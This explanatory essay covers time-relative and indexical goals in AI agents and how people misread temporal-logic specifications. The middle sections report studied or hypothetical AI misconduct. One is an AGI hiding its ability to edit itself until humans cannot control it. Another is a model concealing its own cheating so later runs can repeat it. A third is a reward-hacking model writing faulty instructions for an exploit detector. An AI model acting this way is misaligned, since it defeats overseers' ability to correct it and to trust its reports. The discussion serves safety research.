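Suppose the hyperbolic agent can edit its own utility function on day 0. If it leaves itself alone, it will take the $100 on day 10, which is worth 9.09 by its present standards. If it makes its later self wait, it will get the $120, which is worth 10. It should therefore make the edit if doing so costs less than 0.91. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, state the general principle that a rational AGI should change its utility function if and only if it expects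 to be better off by the standards of its current one. The principle usually counts against changes. A machine that wants paperclips would judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result. But if an agent's preferences between dated outcomes are going to change anyway, the principle favours an edit that prevents this.

Miller and Yampolskiy write the edited weight as 1/(1 + t + m), where t is the delay and m is the number of periods since the edit. The sum t + m is the reward's date, counted from the day of the edit, so the agent has replaced a discount based on distance from the present with one based on a fixed date. On day 10, the $100 gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0 + 10) and the $120 gets 1/(1 + 1 + 10). Their values are still 9.09 and 10, so the agent waits.

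The result depends on when the agent makes the edit. On day 8 it already prefers the $100, so an edit then would make that preference permanent. The day of the edit matters in the same way as the installation date in the banned-list example. The edited agent can also behave differently from the original. On day 100, an agent that edited itself on day 0 would wait a day to get $102 instead of $100, because 102/102 is more than 100/101, while the original would wait only for more than $200.

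A goal can depend on the time without giving an agent any reason to rewrite it. Suppose a robot values a closed door at night and an open door during the day. It acts differently at 03:00 and at noon, but at 03:00 it already prefers that the door be open at noon. A utility function that assigns different values to different dates is therefore stable. The agent has a reason to rewrite its goal only if the relative value of the same dated outcomes changes depending on when it evaluates them.

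Even then, the argument for rewriting applies only to agents that care about the future and will come to care about it differently. An agent that counts only the present minute will disagree with its later self about what to do in the next minute, but it has no motive to prevent this because it gives the next minute no weight.

"Now" can also enter through the choice of utility function. Suppose an agent's goal is to score well at each time by whatever utility function it has at that time. It would then have a reason to change that function to one that any outcome satisfies. An agent that judges outcomes at all times by the function it has today has no such reason. Both goals could be described as "satisfy my preferences", but the first uses the moving reading of "my preferences" and the second uses the fixed reading.

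### Reasons not to rewrite

Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why an AGI might leave its preferences inconsistent, at least at first:

- Its creators may have blocked such changes.
- It may dislike changing itself, or the change may conflict with its other goals.
- It may prefer to bind its later self in some other way, for instance by leaving that self with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information.
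- It may want to hide its ability to edit itself until humans can no longer control it.
- It may have something more urgent to do. As the universe expands, distant resources pass out of reach, so even a few nanoseconds spent on an edit would cost it something.
- It may have no reliable measure of elapsed time.

The last reason is that, under relativity, clocks that move fast or sit near a large mass fall behind others. The edited weight depends on m, the time since the edit, so a later self that disliked the result could change m by travelling near the speed of light or close to a black hole. If the agent sent a copy of itself to another star, less time might pass for the copy, and the two would disagree about m when it returned. The utility function could specify a single clock, such as one on Earth, but a distant copy would still have to work out what that clock showed.

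Miller and Yampolskiy support these reasons with argument only, and know of no model of an agent that has inconsistent preferences and can edit them at a cost. They also claim that an AGI's utility function would almost certainly be time inconsistent if it emerged unpredictably, because most ways of discounting are. This is plausible if the weights depend only on delay, since only exponential discounting is then consistent. But weights that depend only on the date are always consistent, so Miller and Yampolskiy need a reason to expect discounting by delay rather than by date.

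In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge the broader idea that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals in order to achieve them. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a necessary means to a goal it has. On day 10 the hyperbolic agent prefers the $100, and taking it frustrates no preference the agent has that day. The objection seems weaker for day 0, when the agent prefers the $120 and knows it will later choose otherwise, so the edit is a means to something it wants at the time.

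### What a learner takes from examples

So far, someone has written the utility function down. A learned goal comes from examples or rewards, and these may not determine whether it is relative to the present. As an invented illustration, suppose engineers record people working in the warehouse during 2025. The door is closed in every recording, and the engineers train a robot to do what the people did. At least two rules fit:

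- closed during 2025: ∀t (In2025(t) → Closed(door, t))
- closed at whatever time it is: Closed(door, now), on the moving reading

Both rules fit every recording, but the first stops requiring anything on 1 January 2026. Recordings from 2026 would rule it out but would leave "closed during 2025 and 2026". More data of the same kind can never exclude every rule with an end date, so the choice depends on how the learner ranks the rules. If it ranks simpler rules higher, it will probably choose the second. The engineers can also withhold the date from the robot. It then can't apply a rule about 2025 unless something else it sees, such as a new coat of paint on the door, reveals the year.

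A similar ambiguity affects goals about people. Suppose Rosa, the night supervisor, wants the night supervisor to hold the key. Philosophers distinguish three readings of this goal. On the de re ("about the thing") reading, she wants a particular person, Rosa, to hold it. On the de dicto ("about what is said") reading, she wants whoever is night supervisor to hold it. On the de se ("about oneself") reading, she wants what she would express by "I hold the key". All three readings pick out Rosa until someone else takes over the night shift or a robot copies her goal. A robot that copied the de se version would have the goal of holding the key itself.

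One argument applies this distinction to human values. Suppose an AI system uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's values from their behavior, and finds that they care most about human suffering. On the de re reading, this value concerns humans in particular. On the de dicto reading, it concerns whatever fits a description people have in mind, such as being able to reason and suffer, and AI systems might one day fit that description better than humans do. On the de se reading, it concerns "beings like me", so a system that adopted it would care about AI systems.

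On this argument, the de re reading is implausible because it would be a great coincidence if people had chosen, out of all species, just their own. The de dicto reading involves less coincidence but is unstable, since people may not be the beings that best meet the description. The de se reading requires no coincidence, and evolution would be expected to produce such values. A system that accurately learned and adopted human values would therefore care about the wrong beings. The proposed remedy is to keep inverse reinforcement learning but adjust the learned values so that they no longer refer to the system itself. The argument does not establish whether this is possible.

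This argument is only about which reading is most likely in advance, and no experiment supports it. It also conflates inferring a value with adopting it. If a robot infers that Rosa is hungry and wants to eat, it can bring her food without wanting to eat. Engineers who use inverse reinforcement learning can have the system serve the values it infers, so a correct de se reading does no harm. The danger is greater for a system that imitates people, because it can copy the "I" in their goals along with everything else.

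### Do trained models acquire indexical goals?

Recent discussion of this question concerns language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which each attempt at a task, called an episode, earns a reward. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asked whether a model's goals would extend beyond the period that training directly pressures it to care about. If a model learns to pursue reward, it might pursue reward only in the current episode. Because "the current episode" is an indexical like "now", each run of the model would then have a different aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) warns against focusing only on this case, because nearby goals, such as being deployed, may be just as plausible.

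A 2026 post, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, compares the narrow goal with a wider one, reward for every run that shares the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The wider goal is still indexical, since "the runs that share my weights" contains "my", but all runs of one model would agree about it. Safety researchers worry more about the wider goal. Like the agent that counts only the present minute, a model that cares only about the current episode loses nothing if its developers later withdraw it, so it has no reason to hide bad behaviour for the sake of later runs.

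The post gives two reasons a model might identify with all its runs. Text on the internet usually refers to an AI by its model name, as a single thing, and developers train models to keep the same character in every conversation. The post also argues that training may push the other way when episodes affect each other. Suppose a model cheats on a task, and a separate episode then rewards it for an honest account of what it did. A model with the wider goal might conceal the cheating so that later runs could repeat it, and would lose reward in the present episode. Training would then either narrow its goal or teach it to act as if its goal were narrow until training ended.

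For near-future models that seek reward in one of these ways, the post's main author tentatively judges the probability to be 55% for the narrow goal, 25% for the wider goal with such concealment, and 20% for the wider goal without it.

Alex Meinke has questioned two arguments for expecting indexical goals, one of which appeals to persona selection, the idea that later training brings out one of the characters a model has learned from text. Meinke replies that learning from text might equally favour goals about things in the real world. How much a persona explains is also uncertain. Anthropic, which discussed persona selection in February 2026, calls it an important open question whether a model might have sources of agency outside its persona.

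The other argument is that training several agents together would force each to look after its own episode. Meinke finds this plausible but thinks another kind of training is now much more common. A model working on a long task may hand parts of it to copies of itself, or continue from a summary after its working memory fills up. Either practice gives the model a reason to treat other runs as itself.

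The experimental evidence is thin. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. When asked to help build a detector for such exploits, the model wrote faulty instructions, although nobody would use the detector in that episode. Meinke calls this "mild evidence" that the model valued reward partly in a non-indexical way. The 2026 post describes what appears to be the same experiment and calls the evidence weak, because researchers had built the model to show this flaw. The sabotage also fits a general hostility to research on cheating, which need not involve valuing reward in any run. In contrast, the post mentions that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, occasionally expresses concern about the end of a conversation. This suggests that it partly identifies with a single run, but it may also be imitating what people write about endings.

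A more direct test would let a model give up some reward in its own episode so that another run gets more. A model that accepted would show something like the wider goal. If it refused during training, it might have the narrow goal, or it might have the wider goal and be protecting it from change.

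## How often do people and translation software misread these specifications?

A tool that checks a system against an LTL formula gives no warning when the formula differs from what the user meant, so it may approve a robot that leaves the door open. Two researchers became interested in such mistakes at a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though the audience had some knowledge of LTL.

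### Reading and writing formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) followed this up with a study in four rounds. In the first, 90 students on a logic course at an American university wrote questions for one another and answered them, which helped reveal difficulties that experts might overlook. The later rounds used the most productive questions to test how well participants could translate formulas into English, translate English sentences into LTL, and decide whether a trace satisfies a formula. The questions concerned a panel of red, green and blue lights or, in the last round, a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight.

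The second round tested 57 students. The third tested 29 researchers who had already encountered LTL, most of whom worked on verification. In the fourth, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud as they answered.

| Group | Participants | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |

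Every group found writing harder than reading. Each researcher translated only two sentences into LTL, so the 28% comes from 58 answers.

In 2024, Greenman and colleagues reported five more surveys with over 3,000 answers. In three of them, participants answered questions about how LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL, differs from LTL. The other two tested American students on LTL alone, first after only reading a textbook and again around the time of a lecture.

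| Group | Participants | Wrong, judging traces | Wrong, formula to English | Wrong, English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British students, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| British students, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| American students, first survey | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| American students, second survey | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

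The columns show the same order of difficulty in every group. The rows are harder to compare because the groups answered different sets of questions. The researchers did worse than the British students, but many of the researchers had only 15 minutes, and the students had just practised on an LTL survey as homework. No participant had a real system to specify or a tool to show them what their formula meant, so engineers at work might catch some of these mistakes. They would not catch all of them, because a system and its formula can be wrong in the same way.

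### Which errors concern time?

Two of the researchers in the 2022 study developed eleven labels for classifying the wrong answers and tested them by separately labelling the same 28 formulas. Their agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The 2024 study added six labels. The table restates five of the errors for the warehouse, each with a trace on which the correct and mistaken formulas give different results.

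| Meaning | Right formula | Mistaken formula | Separating trace | True on that trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door is always closed | G closed | closed | Door closed at minute 0, open from then on | Mistaken formula |
| Once the alarm sounds, the door stays closed | G (alarm → G closed) | G (alarm → closed) | Alarm at minute 0 only; door closed at minute 0, open from then on | Mistaken formula |
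| The alarm sounds and a minute later the door is closed | alarm ∧ X closed | alarm ∧ closed | Alarm at minute 0; door open at minute 0, closed from then on | Right formula |
| The door is closed now | closed | F closed | Door open at minute 0, closed from then on | Mistaken formula |
| The light is on exactly once | ¬light U (light ∧ X G ¬light) | F (light ∧ X G ¬light) | Light on at minutes 0 and 2 only | Mistaken formula |

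When people wrote formulas in the 2022 study, their most common error was leaving out "always", as in the first two rows. This occurred in 47 of the 285 answers in the second round, or about one in six, and in 7 of the researchers' 58 answers. For every sentence to be translated, at least one participant left out a `G`. Without an outer `G`, a formula such as `closed` constrains only the first state, unless the tool uses floating semantics and tests it at every state. Leaving out the inner `G` in the second row is a mistake even under floating semantics, because `G (alarm → closed)` allows the door to open as soon as the alarm stops.

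People also added "always" when reading formulas. Given red → XXX red, which concerns only the first state and the state three steps later, some participants described a rule that holds whenever the light is on. This formula accounted for eight of the nine errors of this type in the third and fourth rounds. People could be leaving out G when writing and adding it when reading because they believe a formula applies at all times unless marked otherwise.

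The third row shows a formula about the wrong state. Some participants assumed that the right-hand side of "and" or "if" applies to the next state, although in LTL both sides apply to the same state. With the one-minute allowance, "close the door now" is X closed. An author who drops the X requires the door to be closed already when the supervisor speaks. Beginners in the 2024 study also thought repeated Xs covered a stretch of time. For "Red cannot stay on for 3 states in a row", eleven answers had the form G ¬XXX red. That formula forbids the red light from being on at any time from minute 3 onwards, so a single flash at minute 5 would violate it.

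The fourth row is the closest these studies came to testing "now", because a formula without operators is about the present. One question in 2022 asked whether a trace satisfies the formula `red` when the light is off in the first state and on later. Across all the trace questions, 12 answers in the second round and 2 in the fourth treated a formula as if it contained an "eventually" that wasn't there. Greenman and colleagues wondered whether these participants thought that matching could start partway through the trace, but none of the students who reasoned aloud gave any sign of this. When writing formulas, participants more often made the opposite mistake and left out a needed F ("eventually").

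The mistaken formula in the last row would be correct if F referred to the first time the light is on. But F can refer to any later time, so the formula ignores earlier flashes. In 2024, fourteen people made this mistake, and eight of the 24 wrong answers came from the symposium. Greenman and colleagues had earlier found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

Students misread "until" (U) in two ways. About half of them in the second round, and nine of the eleven in the fourth, forgot that U requires its second formula to become true at some time. Others thought that the first formula must become false at that moment. *Eventually, Understanding*, a 2026 set of slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, shows how English encourages the second mistake. If a robot's motor is on until the robot reaches its destination, people expect the motor to stop there. If a robot won't leave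 its dock until its battery is full, they expect it to be free to leave then. But the formula `motor U arrived` allows the motor to keep running after the robot arrives.

Some answers relied on the assumption that a light stays as it is until the formula changes it. The event calculus has such a rule, but LTL does not. If an LTL formula requires only that the door be closed at minute 1, the door can be open at minute 2.

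Some unexpected answers came from ambiguous wording rather than misunderstanding. For "Blue will turn on", some participants required the light to be off first, which is a reasonable reading of "turn on". Greenman and colleagues labeled such answers separately and reworded the questions for the next round. "Close the door" is ambiguous in the same way, since a supervisor may or may not count the order as obeyed if the door was already closed.

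### Is English or the logic to blame?

The labels describe what is wrong with an answer, but not why someone gave it. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (2025), Gordon looks for the cause in English. One example is "The door will open when you approach", which can mean that the door opens every time someone approaches (the habitual reading) or that it opens on one particular occasion. Only the habitual reading needs a G around the formula.

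English sentences also convey more than they state. "The alarm sounded and the door closed" suggests that the alarm came first, though "and" doesn't strictly mean this. Linguists call such a suggestion an implicature. The usual test is whether a speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as one can here by adding "but not in that order". In LTL, ∧ has no such implicature. One researcher in the 2022 study translated "the red light is on in exactly one state" as

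¬red U (red ∧ G ¬red),

which no trace satisfies, because it requires the light to be on and off at the same minute. Reading ∧ as "and then" would repair it, since that shifts G ¬red to the next state, as X does in the correct formula.

Gordon examined the wrong translations into LTL from the third and fourth rounds. He found that habitual readings, implicatures and similar features of English could explain 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25. Eighteen of these 24 mistakes involve the difference between habitual and one-off readings. They include every mistake that Greenman and colleagues attributed to a missing "always", plus one more.

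Gordon's main result is therefore a proposed cause of an error already on the list, and other causes are possible. A participant might understand that a sentence describes a habit but mistakenly believe that LTL tests a formula at every state. Two of the five sentences begin with "Whenever", which makes them hard to read as describing a single event, yet they account for seven of the eighteen cases. For one of them, Gordon replies that "whenever" can refer to a single unknown time, as in "Whenever Tom commits that fix I must merge". That reading is possible but seems strained for a sentence about a light.

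The other tasks also count against an explanation based only on the English sentence, because participants who read "always" into red → XXX red had no English sentence to misread. Gordon could answer that they translated the formula in their heads as "if the light is on, it will be on three steps later", which also has a habitual reading. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, describe independent evidence that ordinary language interferes in this way. In studies from the 1990s, computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, fell back on the shortcuts of everyday language instead of reasoning logically.

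Gordon was the only person who labelled the mistakes, and acknowledges that some may have been random slips or may reflect how people learn English as a second language. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking people to translate both "the door closes when the alarm sounds" and "at every minute, if the alarm is sounding, the door is closed". If people omitted G mostly when translating the first sentence, English would be the likelier cause, whereas if they omitted it equally often in both, a false belief about which states LTL tests would be likelier. The evidence for interference from English is currently better for "and" than for "always", because a mistaken or missing X matches a specific implicature.

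### Can people check a formula that someone else wrote?

Researchers often recommend temporal logic for robots, saying that people can read the specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 making this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but its own authors. They then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The test used signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can put numerical time limits on its operators and make statements about measured quantities.

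The participants saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, with a specification for the blue team. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win the game, whether it allowed plans that lost, or whether no plan could meet it. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for each correct answer.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications in the whole set were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose, which is the more dangerous error for someone checking a robot.

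Familiarity with formal methods correlated modestly with better scores (0.28). Participants with that familiarity were very confident, and their confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

This task is harder than judging one trace because it requires thinking about every plan that the specification permits. Siu and colleagues suggest that some participants looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer could make the same mistake with F closed, which permits a trace in which the door closes at once but also one in which it stays open for a year before closing. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the trace questions from 2022 and found that participants similarly did better on traces that satisfied the formula than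 on traces that violated it.

### Does practice help?

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) used the list of errors to build the LTL Tutor, a free online program presented in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*. The program generates a random formula, describes it in English and offers several formulas as possible translations. The wrong choices come from rules that imitate known errors. For example, the rule for a missing "always" turns G (engine → F headlight) into engine → F headlight. Other questions are about which traces satisfy a formula.

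After a wrong answer, the tutor shows a trace that distinguishes the chosen formula from the correct one. It continually updates its estimate of which misconceptions the learner has, giving more weight to recent mistakes, and generates more questions that target those misconceptions. After five mistakes, the tutor describes the learner's most likely misconception and explains why it is wrong.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. A missing or added "always" accounted for 29% of the wrong answers, more than any other error. This supports the 2022 finding with a wider group of users, though the answer choices were built from the same list of errors. The 23% isn't comparable with the 47% for students who wrote formulas themselves, because recognising a formula is easier than writing one. Some wrong answers may also be due to the program's poor English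 translations of formulas, such as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds".

These figures show which mistakes learners make, but not whether the tutor helps. In their 2026 slides, Prasad and colleagues address that question with a statistical model. It relates a learner's chance of answering correctly to the formula's difficulty and the number of questions already answered, and allows for differences between learners. If that chance rises as learners answer more questions, they are getting better at the tutor's questions. The model has no comparison group, so it can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the course that many users were also taking. Answers to multiple-choice questions also don't show whether learners write better formulas afterwards. A direct test would give half a class the tutor and the other half ordinary exercises, then ask everyone to translate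 new sentences.

### Software that turns English into temporal logic

Programs have translated English into temporal logic for decades. Two tools from 2023 are nl2spec, which uses a large language model and lets the user intervene in the translation, and NL2LTL, a Python package that converts instructions into LTL. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) present ARTEMIS, a tool for formalizing the requirements of safety-critical systems. They write that language models can automate the translation but often get it wrong, so people have to validate the results extensively.

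To measure accuracy, an evaluator has to compare the program's formula with a correct one. Comparing the text isn't enough, because formulas that look different, such as G closed and ¬F ¬closed, can be true on exactly the same traces. For two formulas φ and ψ, software can instead check whether any trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ. The formulas are equivalent if no such trace exists, and otherwise the trace shows where they differ. This check always gives an answer for LTL, and Greenman and colleagues used such a check on many of the human answers.

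The result still depends on which reference formula the evaluator chose. Suppose a test set pairs "close the door now" with X closed, evaluated when the supervisor speaks, and a program returns G X closed. That formula expresses the moving reading, in which "now" is reinterpreted each time the robot consults the order, here every minute. The check would report that the formulas differ, and the evaluator would mark the program wrong. But whether the program made a mistake depends on what the supervisor meant, which neither formula records. A fair test set would either include enough context to settle the reading or accept both formulas.

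None of the five sentences that Gordon reanalysed contains "now", a date or a clock time. They refer to times with phrases such as "in the next state" and "at some point in the future", so the error rates for these sentences don't measure how often people confuse the fixed and moving readings of "now".

Language models may well share some of the human errors. Gordon notes that they have difficulty with implicatures and expressions of time, and that their training data contains relatively little temporal logic. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, add that a model may have absorbed human misconceptions. They also give an example that involves dates, though not temporal logic. In September 2025 they asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) to check dates in day-month-year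 form. The pattern it returned has the month first, so it accepts 12-31-2025 and rejects 31-12-2025. One output doesn't establish an error rate, but this mistake is easy to miss until someone tries a date.

If a model writes the formula, a person still has to review it. Reading the formula may not be enough, since reviewers in the capture-the-flag study tended to approve specifications that allowed a loss. Gordon expects reviewing machine-written formulas to be difficult in the same ways as writing them by hand.

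### Patterns and structured English

A specification pattern is a ready-made formula with blanks. An author who wants "whenever α holds, β will eventually hold" fills in α and β in the pattern G (α → F β). Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published a well-known collection in 1999, based on examples from industry and research, and others have since compiled patterns for robots. Patterns should prevent some of the most common errors, because an author can't forget a G that the pattern already contains. They help less with a sentence like "the door will open when you approach", because the author must still choose between a pattern for one occasion and a pattern for every occasion. In 2024, Greenman and colleagues objected that research on these collections and on programs that translate English had not examined what people misunderstand. Even if a collection contains the formulas that authors often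 need, they may not choose the right one.

Another remedy is to replace the symbols with English words. The capture-the-flag study compared the raw formula, an indented version in English, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but the presentation had no significant effect on their accuracy. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols aren't the main obstacle. A formula written in English words keeps its structure, and the reader still has to work out which traces it permits.

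Using English words as operator names can even add errors. In the second round of the 2022 study, students used a language that writes G as "always", F as "eventually" and X as "after". In English, "after" usually connects two events, as in "the light is on after the alarm". Some students used it this way, although the operator takes only one formula, written after it. The software accepted this because it treated a space between two formulas as "and". Greenman and colleagues later renamed the operator "next_state", which seemed to help, and the maintainers of the related language Alloy agreed to stop treating a space as "and".

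Greenman and colleagues also suggest letting authors label a state and refer back to it, which would help them avoid writing formulas about the wrong state. For example, an author who has labelled the minute of the alarm as i could write that the door is closed at i + 1, without working out which state X starts from. Labels bring back something like a time argument. They are also similar to the downarrow operator, which makes automated reasoning harder, so a language designer would have to restrict the use of labels.

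### Showing people traces

The remedy with the best evidence is to show people traces on which the candidate formulas disagree. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called PICK for this. A language model or another source supplies several candidates, and PICK finds examples that some candidates accept and others reject. The user says whether each example fits what they want. By default, PICK drops a candidate once it has disagreed with two of the user's answers.

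Take "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first", with two candidates from the slides:

- red ∧ F G ¬red
- ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

If the light is on at minutes 0 and 1 and off from then on, only the upper formula is true. If it is on only at minute 1, only the lower formula is true. A user who can't read either formula can still reject the first trace and accept the second.

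Prasad and colleagues tested PICK most directly on regular expressions, with 50 people in each of three groups. One group chose from a list of candidates without help, and the other two used PICK, classifying examples with or without the list in view. On a problem about strings of the letters a and b, 22% of the unaided group found the right expression, compared with 60% and 72% of the PICK groups. On a problem about valid dates, all the candidates were wrong, and 26% of the unaided group recognised this, compared with 70% and 66% of the PICK groups. The gains on the other two problems were smaller, and only one of them was statistically significant.

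The participants who worked on LTL had essentially no knowledge of it. The candidates were formulas that people had written in the earlier studies, including their mistakes. Prasad and colleagues report that these novices matched participants with training in LTL. The median user classified 13 traces when there were nine candidates, 10 when there were seven, and 8 when there were three. The result suggests that people can recognise what they want in a trace when they couldn't express it as a formula. It doesn't mean that novices can replace a trained author, because choosing among existing formulas is easier than writing one. The method also avoids the capture-the-flag participants' bias towards approval, because users compare several candidates instead of judging a single specification as valid or invalid. Siu and colleagues had recommended both this kind of comparison and the use of example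 runs.

The method can find the right formula only if someone or something has proposed it. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) studies when labelled examples determine an LTL formula uniquely, up to equivalence. Without a list of candidates, every other LTL formula is a possible rival, and no finite set of traces can do this for G closed. For any minute n, the formula "the door is closed at every minute except perhaps minute n" differs from G closed only on the trace in which the door is open at minute n and at no other time. A finite set of examples leaves out that trace for some n, so it can't exclude every rival. But with a list of four candidates, six traces are always enough to separate those that differ, one for each pair.

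Showing someone traces can also reveal which reading of "now" they intend. For "close the door now", a trace in which the door is open at minute 0, closed at minute 1 and open at minute 2 satisfies X closed but not G X closed. For the banned list, a trace in which the list changes can distinguish the three formulas only if it also marks when the manager wrote the instruction and when the engineer installed it. Without those marks, a program that treats the first state as "now" fixes the reading before the user sees an example.
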